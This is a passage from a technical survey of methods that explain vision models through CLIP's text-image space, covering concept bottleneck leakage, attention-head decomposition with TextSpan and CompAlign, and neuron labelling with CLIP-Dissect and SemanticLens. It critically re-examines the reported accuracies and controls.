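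This arithmetic correctly explains how the bottleneck's scores produced its decision. The picture's colour may not have caused the error, though, because the scores predicted colours less reliably than any other attributes. The score for "blue" could partly reflect an open horizon or a harbour. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that models are often more sensitive to noise in the background of ship pictures than to noise on the ship, so some kind of background cue is plausible. Recolouring the sky and running the picture again would test whether the cue is the colour blue.

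The explanation also applies only to the new classifier, not to ResNet-50's own head. The two share an encoder, but the new head learned its weights separately, so ResNet-50 might well have recognised the truck.

### Information leakage and random concepts

Even with 93.8% accuracy, the 28 scores may not measure the concepts they are named after, because the linear layer only needs scores that differ between classes. If "wheels" scored 0.24 for most cars and 0.27 for most trucks, the classifier could use that score to tell them apart, though both have wheels.

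This is information leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as a predicted concept value encoding more than the probability that the concept is present. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, by

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Here, I is mutual information, Ĉ_i is the predicted concept, C_i the true concept and Y the class. In the other form, inter-concept leakage, one concept's score contains information about another beyond what their true labels share. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage makes a model harder to correct as well as to interpret. A user who changes the "wheels" score to fix a mistake may also change whatever else it encodes.

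A concept bottleneck can classify images fairly accurately even when its concept names are unrelated to them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with either random strings of letters or words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. In both cases, linear bottlenecks still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.30% for a linear classifier applied directly to the same ResNet-50 features.

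Suppose an encoder has two features, with values 3 and 1 for some picture. Let the score for "jurisprudentes" be their sum, 4, and the score for "fifth" their difference, 2. Half the sum of the scores gives back 3, and half their difference gives back 1. The final layer can therefore recover both features and ignore the words. In general, if W_c turns features into concept scores and W_f turns scores into classes, then

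W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

and the bottleneck is equivalent to a single linear classifier W. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. The bottleneck of Moayeri and colleagues has nearly the same structure, with an affine aligner, a fixed matrix of text embeddings and a linear layer. The only nonlinear step is the length normalisation in cosine similarity.

The number of concepts matters as well. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound on how well k random concept scores can stand in for d features. If a linear classifier has weights w, the expected squared error E of the best copy built from the random scores satisfies

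E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 28 concepts and 2,048 features, 1 − k/d is still 0.986, so the bound gives little reason to expect random concepts to work on RIVAL10.

But the bound may be far too pessimistic, because features tend to vary in many fewer than d directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if the features lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace, as few as m random scores can recover them exactly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, established bottleneck methods were only slightly more accurate than using the same number of random projections.

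Moayeri and colleagues don't report a control for the RIVAL10 experiment that sends 28 random words through the same aligner. If the random words reached 60%, the attribute names would clearly matter, but if they reached 93%, the reported 93.8% would be almost no evidence that the names matter.

Different sets of sensible concepts can give nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy can't identify a single explanation. The ImageNet bottleneck in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) averaged 71.95% accuracy with the original concepts, which came from the language model GPT-3, and 71.89% with a newly generated list. The concepts and weights behind a decision could still be quite different between the two.

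### Checking the concept scores directly

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared concept scores with true labels on RIVAL10, using a CLIP model's own image embeddings and no aligner. The concept bottleneck model classified 95.63% of pictures correctly, but only 58.85% of its concept predictions were right. On the harder bird dataset CUB, the figures were 75.84% and 24.43%, and CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to its other body parts.

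The 58.85% accuracy is consistent with the AUROC of 0.8 from the 2023 paper, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also requires a decision about which concepts count as present. But the 58.85% means that some of the errors on RIVAL10 probably come from CLIP's scores, before any aligner is involved.

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a more controlled test on synthetic pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. They trained bottlenecks on concept labels from the vision models CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, the last of which is an object detector. For comparison, they also used true labels with random errors in 25% of them. They measured class accuracy with a trained final layer and again with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

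| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained layer had compensated for wrong concepts almost perfectly. One could easily run the same check on RIVAL10 by converting the translated scores to yes or no and giving them to the classifier trained on true attributes, which reached 94.5%.

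The random errors did so little damage because they were unrelated to the features, so they averaged out in training. But if a labelling model systematically marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns to predict "boat" from water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the encoder's features. This requires true labels, and the correlation alone can mislead. Grounding DINO scored best on correlation of the three labelling models, at 0.142, yet its concepts were nearly useless under the correct rule.

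### Remedies for leakage

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class, which removes the small differences that carry extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that leakage can still occur, though it is weaker.

Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step between the features and the concept scores, so that the two layers can no longer collapse into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, which shows that the choice of concepts matters with this design. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

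They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each picture, they turn the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and can be at most ln 100, or about 4.605. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.660 for relevant concepts, 4.504 for Roman law and 4.565 for random strings. It separated the lists less well on CUB, where attributes chosen by people scored 4.305 and Roman law 4.491.

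Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts each class can use. Their metric, the Number of Effective Concepts, is the average number of nonzero weights per class, and they compare models at the same value, such as five. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of limit isn't enough to prevent leakage. With random words as concepts, Srivastava and colleagues' method came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted model on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The method looked for each concept only in pictures of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every picture for every concept, the random words did substantially worse. They say that leakage remains, because the random words still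 beat chance by a wide margin.

A more direct approach is to supply some concept labels. Selvaraj and colleagues trained an extra layer on a few labelled pictures per class, which raised concept accuracy on RIVAL10 from 58.85% to 77.48% and class accuracy to 98.47%. This is probably the most convincing of these remedies, because it improves the concepts themselves. But it gives up the main attraction of concept translation, the ability to add a new concept by writing only a phrase.

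Low measured leakage is not sufficient evidence either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs, and one had almost no measured concept-task leakage (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck) because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Distribution shift and image retrieval

Moayeri and colleagues also used translated features to describe whole datasets. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, is difficult for ImageNet models. The team computed the similarity of each mapped ResNet-50 feature vector to "indoors" and compared the distributions for ObjectNet and ImageNet. ObjectNet's scores were clearly higher, and the difference was significant under a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

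The result agrees with what is known about ObjectNet, but it is a weak test because the experimenters chose a concept they expected to differ. They propose tracking a bank of concepts and flagging those that shift, which would be a harder test. In large datasets, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the system would need to rank shifts by size.

The "indoors" score could also reflect the objects rather than the setting, because homes contain chairs and kettles, while ImageNet contains many animals. Comparing only the object classes that the two datasets share would help separate these effects. Even if the setting does differ, that may not be why a model fails on ObjectNet.

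For image retrieval, they combined several concepts, each with its own threshold. A search for a dog on a beach at sunset kept pictures whose similarity was at least 2.25 standard deviations above average for "a dog" and at least 2 for both "the beach" and "the sunset". If the three scores were independent and normally distributed, only about six pictures in a million would pass. More would actually pass, because beaches and sunsets often appear together.

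Using a separate threshold for each concept worked better than using one long phrase, partly because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. To exclude a concept, the search keeps pictures with low similarity to it. In the search for orange cats that are not indoors, the threshold for "indoors" was the average similarity, so "not indoors" only meant less similar to "indoors" than the average picture.

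The retrieved pictures mostly fit the queries, but Moayeri and colleagues report no precision or recall, and they chose different thresholds for each search. The examples show that the method can find rare combinations, but not how many matching pictures it misses.

### Turning class vectors into words

All these tests begin with a phrase that someone has chosen, whereas concept-to-text generates a word from a vector. Moayeri and colleagues took the weight vector for each class in three ImageNet classifiers, rescaled it and mapped it into CLIP space. They passed the result to ZeroCap, a captioning method in which a CLIP embedding guides the language model GPT-2. They used the prompt "Image of a" and limited the output to one word to reduce invented details.

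Human raters saw each word next to a collage of pictures from the class. They could answer that it described the main object, a similar object, another object common in the pictures, or nothing in them. The headline result counts the first three answers as relevant:

| Classifier | Relevant | Main or similar object | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.14% | 88.37% | 71.36% |
| Swin | 94.48% | 84.60% | 69.51% |
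| DINO vision transformer | 92.18% | 76.45% | 60.47% |

Many words were close but too broad or slightly wrong, such as "lizard" for an American alligator and "python" for a boa constrictor.

The raters seem to have been lenient. In a random sample of 45 classes, the words for the Swin classifier included "previously" for pot pie, "3" for ballpoint pen, "member" for T-shirt, "swarm" for poncho, "a" for golf ball, and "building" for basenji, a breed of dog. Those six words alone make up 13% of the sample, yet the raters judged only 5.5% of Swin's words unrelated.

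The raters' agreement was also barely above chance. Two people rated each word, and for ResNet-50 they agreed 91.27% of the time on whether it was related. If each had independently labeled 95.14% of the words related at random, they would still have agreed about 90.8% of the time. Observed agreement was 89.77% for Swin and 85.77% for the DINO transformer, compared with 89.6% and 85.6% expected by chance. The raters therefore hardly agreed on which words were unrelated. Including some words from the wrong classes would have shown how often raters accept a word that doesn't fit.

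In about 10% of cases, the word described another common object instead of the main one, such as "freeway" for the class "water tower". Moayeri and colleagues suggest using such words to find spurious features, which are things a classifier relies on that aren't part of the object. "Freeway" may reflect such a feature, but the association could also come from CLIP, GPT-2 or the aligner. To check, one could remove the roads from pictures of water towers and see whether the classifier's score for the class falls.

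## Translating single attention heads and layers

An aligner fitted to a model's final feature vector can detect the concept "in a tree" in that vector, but it can't identify which part of the network supplied the concept. This is easier to investigate in a vision transformer, because the final vector is a sum of vectors from the network's individual parts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to translate CLIP's own image encoder piece by piece in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*.

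### A transformer's output as a sum

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a vector called a token. It also has a class token, whose final value represents the whole picture. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the tokens' existing values.

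CLIP's embedding of a picture x is therefore the starting value of the class token, z₀, plus everything the layers added to it, all projected into CLIP space by a matrix P:

E_image(x) = P z₀ + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c_{i,l,h} + Σ_l m_l

Here m_l is the projected output of the MLP in layer l, and c_{i,l,h} is the projected contribution of token i to the output of head h in layer l. This contribution is c_{i,l,h} = P α_i W z_i, where α_i is the head's attention weight for the token, W is the head's matrix, and z_i is the token's representation as it enters the layer.

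Every term is a vector in CLIP space, so one can compare it with a phrase without an aligner. Summing the terms over i gives one head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives one patch's contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues turned the patch contributions into heat maps for class names and used them to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images. They labeled 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for Grad-CAM, the best of the older methods on this measure. The heat maps are approximate because a token deep in the network may already contain information from other patches.

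The sum covers only direct contributions. If a head in layer 5 detects bark and a head in layer 22 uses that to add "tree" to the class token, that contribution is counted under layer 22.

To find which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean ablation). Replacing all the MLP terms in CLIP's ViT-L/14 model lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, so the researchers labelled only the 64 heads in those four layers.

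### Labelling a head with TextSpan

TextSpan, the labelling procedure, chooses phrases from a pool of 3,498 image descriptions generated by ChatGPT. It first records a head's contribution for many pictures and projects the phrase embeddings onto the space that these contributions span. It then takes the dot product of every phrase with every contribution and picks the phrase whose dot products vary most across the pictures. It removes that phrase's direction from the contributions and from the other phrases, then picks again.

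Removing each chosen direction keeps near-synonyms from filling TextSpan's list. Suppose a head contributes (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four pictures, and the pool has "a triangle" at (1, 0), "a pyramid" at (0.8, 0.6) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances of their dot products with the head's contributions are 4.5, 3.06 and 0.5, so TextSpan picks "a triangle" first. Removing that direction leaves (0, 0.6) for "a pyramid" and (0, 1) for "red", with variances of 0.18 and 0.5, so the second pick is "red".

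Some heads in ViT-L/14 had lists with an obvious theme. One list in layer 22 began with "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", and another consisted of phrases describing photos of letters. Other lists had no clear theme. The lists can also be misread because variance ignores sign. A phrase can make a list because the head's output points away from it for many pictures.

Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto the 60 phrases chosen for that head and averaged out everything else. Accuracy was still 72.77%. This is limited evidence for the phrases, because each head's output in ViT-L/14 has only 64 dimensions (a width of 1,024 divided among 16 heads), and 60 directions cover nearly all of them. The phrases also gave higher accuracy than common English words or random directions at every list length from 10 to 60, which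 is better evidence.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) showed in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that TextSpan is almost the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm. The main difference is that TextSpan selects by the variance of the dot products, while the older algorithm uses the sum of their absolute values. They also labelled each head using only its first principal component. For some heads this gave nearly the same phrases as TextSpan, and for others quite different ones. In late layers the first component explains only about 10% of a head's variance, so a label based on it may leave out most of what the head does.

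A person also has to decide that TextSpan's phrases about arches, triangles and ovals all describe "shape". *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's phrases fit a single label.

### RepDecompose

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, transformers that have no text encoder. Even the sum is hard to write out for some of these models. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches, while MaxViT mixes convolutions with two kinds of attention. Anyone working out the algebra by hand would have to start again for each design.

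RepDecompose automates the algebra by working backwards from the final representation through the model's computation graph. Software can record this graph as the model processes a picture, and it shows the operation that produced each value. At an addition, RepDecompose decomposes both inputs. At a linear operation, it applies the operation to each contribution separately and divides any constant offset equally among them. It treats the joined outputs of several heads as a sum of vectors padded with zeros. At a nonlinear operation, it stops and keeps the operation's output as one contribution.

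Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, is not linear. Balasubramanian and colleagues follow Gandelsman and colleagues in treating the mean and standard deviation as constants for a given picture. Suppose two heads contribute (1, 0) and (1, 4), for a total of (2, 4). The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised total is (−1, 1). Subtracting half the mean from each head's contribution gives (−0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 2.5), which also add up to (−1, 1). But without the second head, the mean and standard deviation would be different. The contributions therefore account exactly for the output the model produced, but only approximately for what it would produce with a part removed.

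The algorithm could also trace how one component acts through another, but the number of terms would become too large, so Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at each component's input. For DeiT, they kept the 60 heads and five MLPs in the last five blocks separate and combined everything earlier into one vector. Swin had 134 separate components and MaxViT had 156.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used mean ablation to decide which layers to study, starting from the last and working backwards. The ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 fell to zero after they removed the last few layers. The accuracy of DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT fell more gradually, reaching zero only after they removed more than half the layers. Removing MaxViT's last four layers hardly affected its accuracy. They conclude that models trained on ImageNet encode the useful features redundantly across layers. But CLIP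 and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images, and six models are too few to separate the possible causes.

### One near-orthogonal map per component

The contributions of heads and layers in DeiT or Swin lie in the model's own space. In principle, one linear map W could translate them all into CLIP's space, since W(c₁ + c₂) = Wc₁ + Wc₂. But if training only compares the translated total with CLIP's embedding, W can mistranslate c₁ as long as an opposite error on c₂ cancels it.

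W can also change which feature dominates a component. Suppose a head's output varies by 2 along a "shape" direction and by 1 along a "texture" direction. A map that halves the first and triples the second turns these into 1 and 3, and TextSpan would then label the head with textures. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore state two conditions for a set of maps f_i, one per component:

1. Within a component, if ‖u‖ ≤ ‖v‖, then ‖f_i(u)‖ ≤ ‖f_i(v)‖.
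2. Between components, if ‖u‖ ≤ ‖v‖, then ‖f_i(u)‖ ≤ ‖f_j(v)‖.

They prove that both conditions hold only if f_iᵀf_i = kI for every i, with the same constant k. If two vectors have equal length, each is at most as long as the other, so by the first condition their images must also have equal length. A linear map with this property can rotate and reflect vectors, but it must scale them all by the same factor. The second condition makes this factor the same for all components.

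CompAlign, the resulting method, learns the maps by minimising

L = E[1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀf_i − I‖_F

E is the average over the training pictures, which need no labels; z_CLIP is CLIP's embedding of the picture; and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term aligns the translated total with CLIP's direction. Fixing k at 1 does not limit this alignment, because cosine similarity does not depend on overall scale. The second term penalises maps that are far from orthogonal, with λ set to 1/768.

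The maps can't be exactly orthogonal if CLIP space has fewer dimensions than the model's space. DeiT-B/16 has 768 features, so each map into a 512-dimensional CLIP space would send at least 256 independent directions to zero, however strong the orthogonality penalty.

A more serious objection is that the conditions restrict only lengths. One component's map may rotate the "shape" direction towards CLIP's "shape" while another's rotates the same direction towards "texture". If two attention heads in DeiT add the same vector, DeiT's classification head cannot distinguish them, yet CompAlign could give them different descriptions. The theorem is a good argument for near-orthogonal maps, but not for a separate map for each component, because a single orthogonal map shared by all components would also satisfy both conditions.

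### Agreement with labels from DeiT's own head

To test the maps, Balasubramanian and colleagues first described DeiT-B/16's components without using CLIP. They ran TextSpan on the class weight vectors of the model's own head, which lie in the same space as the components' contributions, to get ten reference classes for each component. Then they translated the components into CLIP space, ran TextSpan on CLIP's embeddings of the class names, and counted how many of the ten classes matched exactly.

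| Maps | Exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One shared map, no penalty | 8% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Ten classes drawn at random from 1,000 would match 1% of the ten reference classes on average. All three methods did much better, but CompAlign's 18.5% still means that on average fewer than two of its ten labels agreed with the reference.

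Most of the improvement came from using separate maps. The orthogonality penalty added 3 points, or about one more matching label for every three components, but Balasubramanian and colleagues give no error bars. They also didn't test a single map with the penalty, so it's unclear whether that would have done as well.

Exact matching is too strict in some ways. For one component, the reference list included "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "desk", "library", "shoji screen", "bathtub" and "dining table". CompAlign's list repeated the last three and added "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", which count as misses although a reader would see that they fit the same theme. But it also contained "snorkel", "red wolf", "Norwich terrier" and "gyromitra", a mushroom. Someone who saw only CompAlign's list might not conclude that the component responds to furnished rooms. A count of matches by theme would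 probably be well above 18.5%, but far below 100%.

The reference labels may also be unreliable. Each pick in TextSpan affects all the later ones, so a near tie between two classes at the start can lead to different lists. Running TextSpan on the original DeiT contributions separately for two halves of the images would show how often the two sets of labels agree. If they agreed only 40% of the time, the 18.5% figure would look much better. The reference labels also include only ImageNet classes, so they can't be used to test whether the maps preserve concepts like "striped" or "indoors", which are the kind that make translation useful.

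### Scoring components by feature

Many components don't have a single role to label, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also score how much each one contributes to a chosen feature. For "pattern", they embed phrases such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" with CLIP's text encoder and turn the embeddings into K perpendicular directions b_k. The score of component i is

score_i = (1/K) Σ_k corr( b_k · f_i(c_i), b_k · Σ_j f_j(c_j) )

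where corr is the correlation across pictures. A component scores high if its movement along the pattern directions follows that of the whole representation.

For "location", they ranked DeiT's components by this score and used groups of three to search for pictures of forests and beaches. A large share of the groups retrieved suitable pictures, and lower-ranked groups did worse. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any feature, though several together could encode one well. A label such as "the texture head" would therefore be misleading for these models.

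A second kind of search used the scores only to select components, then compared pictures in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the "pattern" components returned leopards, and the "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. This comparison did not use CLIP's space, so the specialisation is a property of the model. However, the examples were selected, and Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the number of components for each picture.

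They also compared the ranking with a second one, based on how closely each translated component tracked CLIP's own similarity to the phrases. The average rank correlation across features ranged from 0.684 for DeiT to 0.849 for MaxViT. The two rankings are not independent, because both use the translated components and the maps are trained to make the sum of those components resemble CLIP's embedding.

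In a more demanding test on several models, Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of heads with the highest scores (about 19 of 384 in a large model), set everything else to zero and measured classification accuracy. They used the class names as the feature phrases. For comparison, they also ranked heads by plain correlation with the model's output, ignoring the classes. They averaged the results over ten datasets.

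| Heads kept | OpenCLIP-L | BLIP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 33% | 28% |
| Top 5% by correlation with the output | 71% | 58% |
| Top 5% by feature score | 73% | 60% |
| Full model | 70% | 59% |

The score identifies useful heads, but the phrases add only about two points over a ranking that doesn't use them. Much of the score seems to reflect a head's general importance. The phrases helped more on digits, raising OpenCLIP-L's accuracy on house numbers from 48% to 57%.

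The most surprising result was on handwritten digits, where the full OpenCLIP-L model classified 54% correctly and the selected heads alone classified 84% correctly. Those heads evidently encode digits in a form that matches the text, but the other contributions to the final feature vector obscure it. An aligner fitted to that vector receives only the total, so when a translated model fails at a task, as the ImageNet models did on digits, a few of its heads might still have succeeded.

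### Removing the background from bird classifiers

The most practical application is removing the components that encode an unwanted cue, such as the background in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers that rely on the background do badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

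Gandelsman and colleagues picked CLIP's location heads by reading their TextSpan phrases, then mean-ablated those heads. For ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they removed ten random heads instead, the best of five attempts reached 57.7%. The choice of heads clearly mattered, but part of the gain may come from removing almost any heads.

Balasubramanian and colleagues automatically selected the ten components in each model that scored high on "location" relative to the bird class, then mean-ablated them without retraining.

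| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean of four groups, before | Mean of four groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

CLIP's accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. This drop would be expected if the ablation removed information about the background, which had been helping in those groups. Swin's accuracy did not fall in either group.

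This is stronger evidence than the match rates because the experimenters changed the components they had identified through the translation, and the predictions changed in the expected direction. But they report no random control like that of Gandelsman and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gains, such as the 3.7 points for Swin and MaxViT, depends on the choice of components.

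*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) extended head labelling to models that generate text. It used the model's own output vocabulary as the dictionary, so it needed neither CLIP nor a learned map. In the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers reversed the sign of the eight heads most associated with country names, 0.8% of the total. Answers that were country names got noticeably worse, while other answers declined more slowly. As a control, they reversed random sets of heads, matched for number and layer, and found no significant effect.

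Heads may still be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output of CLIP's ResNet versions, which end in an attention layer, into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head. A single direction in CLIP space approximates each pair's contribution well. The approximation is worse for whole neurons, where reducing each contribution to its main direction lowers accuracy by about 4%.

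## Placing neurons in CLIP space through example images

A learned map can connect a vision model with CLIP by translating a whole feature vector or the output of a single head. Another method finds the images that activate a neuron most, passes them through CLIP's image encoder, and looks for a phrase that fits them. This requires no training, so it can be applied to any layer. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, "neuron" here means one channel of a layer.

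### CLIP-Dissect step by step

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced an algorithm that takes three inputs: the network, a set of N unlabelled probe images, and a list of M candidate concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

1. Embed every probe image and every concept with CLIP, and store their dot products in an N × M matrix P, so that P_ij = I_i · T_j.
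2. Run the probe images through the network. Average the neuron's activations over all positions in each picture, which gives a list q of N numbers, one per picture.
3. Compare q with every column of P and label the neuron with the concept that matches best.

The obvious way to compare them, cosine similarity, works badly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the neuron. Their preferred matching function, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), uses only the 100 pictures with the highest activations. A softmax turns each row of P into probabilities p(t|x), which express how well concept t fits picture x compared with the other candidates. The score of a concept is then

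score(t) = Σ_x log(1 + w_x (p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t)

The weight w_x falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth. If every weight were 1, the sum would be the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. The last term, p(t), is the average of this product over all neurons in the layer.

Suppose a neuron has only two top pictures, both of zebras and both with a weight of 1. CLIP gives "animal" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and "zebra" 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.30 and 0.12, so "animal" fits better. But if the layer's averages are 0.20 for "animal" and 0.01 for "zebra", the scores are ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and ln(0.12/0.01) = 2.48, so "zebra" scores higher. SoftWPMI therefore gives higher scores to words that fit this neuron better than the others in its layer. The weights also limit the effect of a single bad match, since the score falls by only 6.2 even if p(t|x) is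 zero for the top picture.

### Output neurons and the choice of probe images

Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden neuron, but each output neuron of a classifier stands for a known class. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using the class names as candidate labels, and counted how many labels exactly matched the neuron's class.

| Probe images | Correct with SoftWPMI | Correct with cosine similarity |
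|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 8.5% |
| Broden | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% | 11.4% |

Every row uses the same neurons and candidate names, so the differences within a column come entirely from the probe images. With CIFAR-100, more than half of the labels were wrong.

The 95% figure is also a best case, because training had made these neurons respond to the named classes, the probe images showed those classes, and CLIP recognises them well. A hidden neuron may have none of these advantages.

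CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used it to name the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a heron neuron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng present this as a strength, and the result is striking because methods that need labelled examples of a concept could not achieve it. But CLIP-Dissect mislabelled the other 109 neurons. For a hidden neuron, a user would have no class name to check the label against, and the pictures would not show the thing the label names.

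CLIP-Dissect did better than two older methods, Network Dissection and MILAN, when its candidate labels were common English words. Network Dissection compares a neuron's active regions with pixel labels, and MILAN trains a captioning model on human descriptions of neurons. The average sentence similarity between a neuron's label and the true class name was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect was also faster. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took about 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

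### Hidden neurons

For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng relied mainly on human ratings. Two evaluators looked at the ten top pictures for each of 500 neurons and scored whether the label fitted as 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe or 0 for no. The average was 0.655, and layer averages ranged from 0.410 to 0.815. In a larger crowdsourced study, labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Random words averaged 2.61, so a rating slightly above the middle of the scale is weak evidence for any particular label, though the random words were rated on a much smaller sample of neurons.

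These ratings cover only the strongest activations. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, pictures from the top 0.1% of activations usually fitted the label, but those from the top 1% and 5% often showed different things. Labels for colours remained more accurate. Some of this decline is unavoidable because each class has only 50 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector of one class would have no correct pictures left beyond that point. But a neuron can also affect predictions at ordinary activation levels, and Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that some neurons may have different functions at different levels.

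Another problem is that CLIP represents the whole picture, not just the part that activated the neuron. In the first layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron "underwater" that probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" that probably responds to stripes. It also failed to identify the background for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP-Dissect makes the problem worse by averaging activations over the picture, which discards their location. Human annotators also chose "underwater" for the blue neuron, so looking at the pictures that activate a neuron most does not always reveal the mistake.

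Oikarinen and Weng also ran a test that did not depend on human judgement of the top pictures. For each ImageNet picture, they found the hidden neuron in ResNet-50 that contributed most to the predicted class, then guessed the class from that neuron's label. The guess was correct for 10.28% of pictures with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. They had not expected high accuracy, because the neuron contributing most to a class often has a role other than representing that class. The comparison favours CLIP-Dissect but gives little indication of how many of its labels are right.

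Later work produced better labels by using language models to write them. *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes both creators of CLIP-Dissect, reports that its labels were more than twice as likely as the best baseline's to be the preferred explanation of a neuron.

### How SemanticLens turns a neuron into a vector

CLIP-Dissect labels each neuron. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead give each neuron a position in CLIP space, so that users can search a network with text or compare two networks. Fraunhofer HHI, the team's research institute, lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

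SemanticLens first collects the pictures that activate neuron k most, usually 30. It uses real pictures because synthetic ones often look unlike the training data. It then crops each picture to the part that matters for the neuron. To find that part, a technique called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the activation back to the pixels, and the crop leaves out areas with less than 1% of the highest relevance. If E_k is the set of crops and F is CLIP's image encoder, the neuron's vector is their average embedding:

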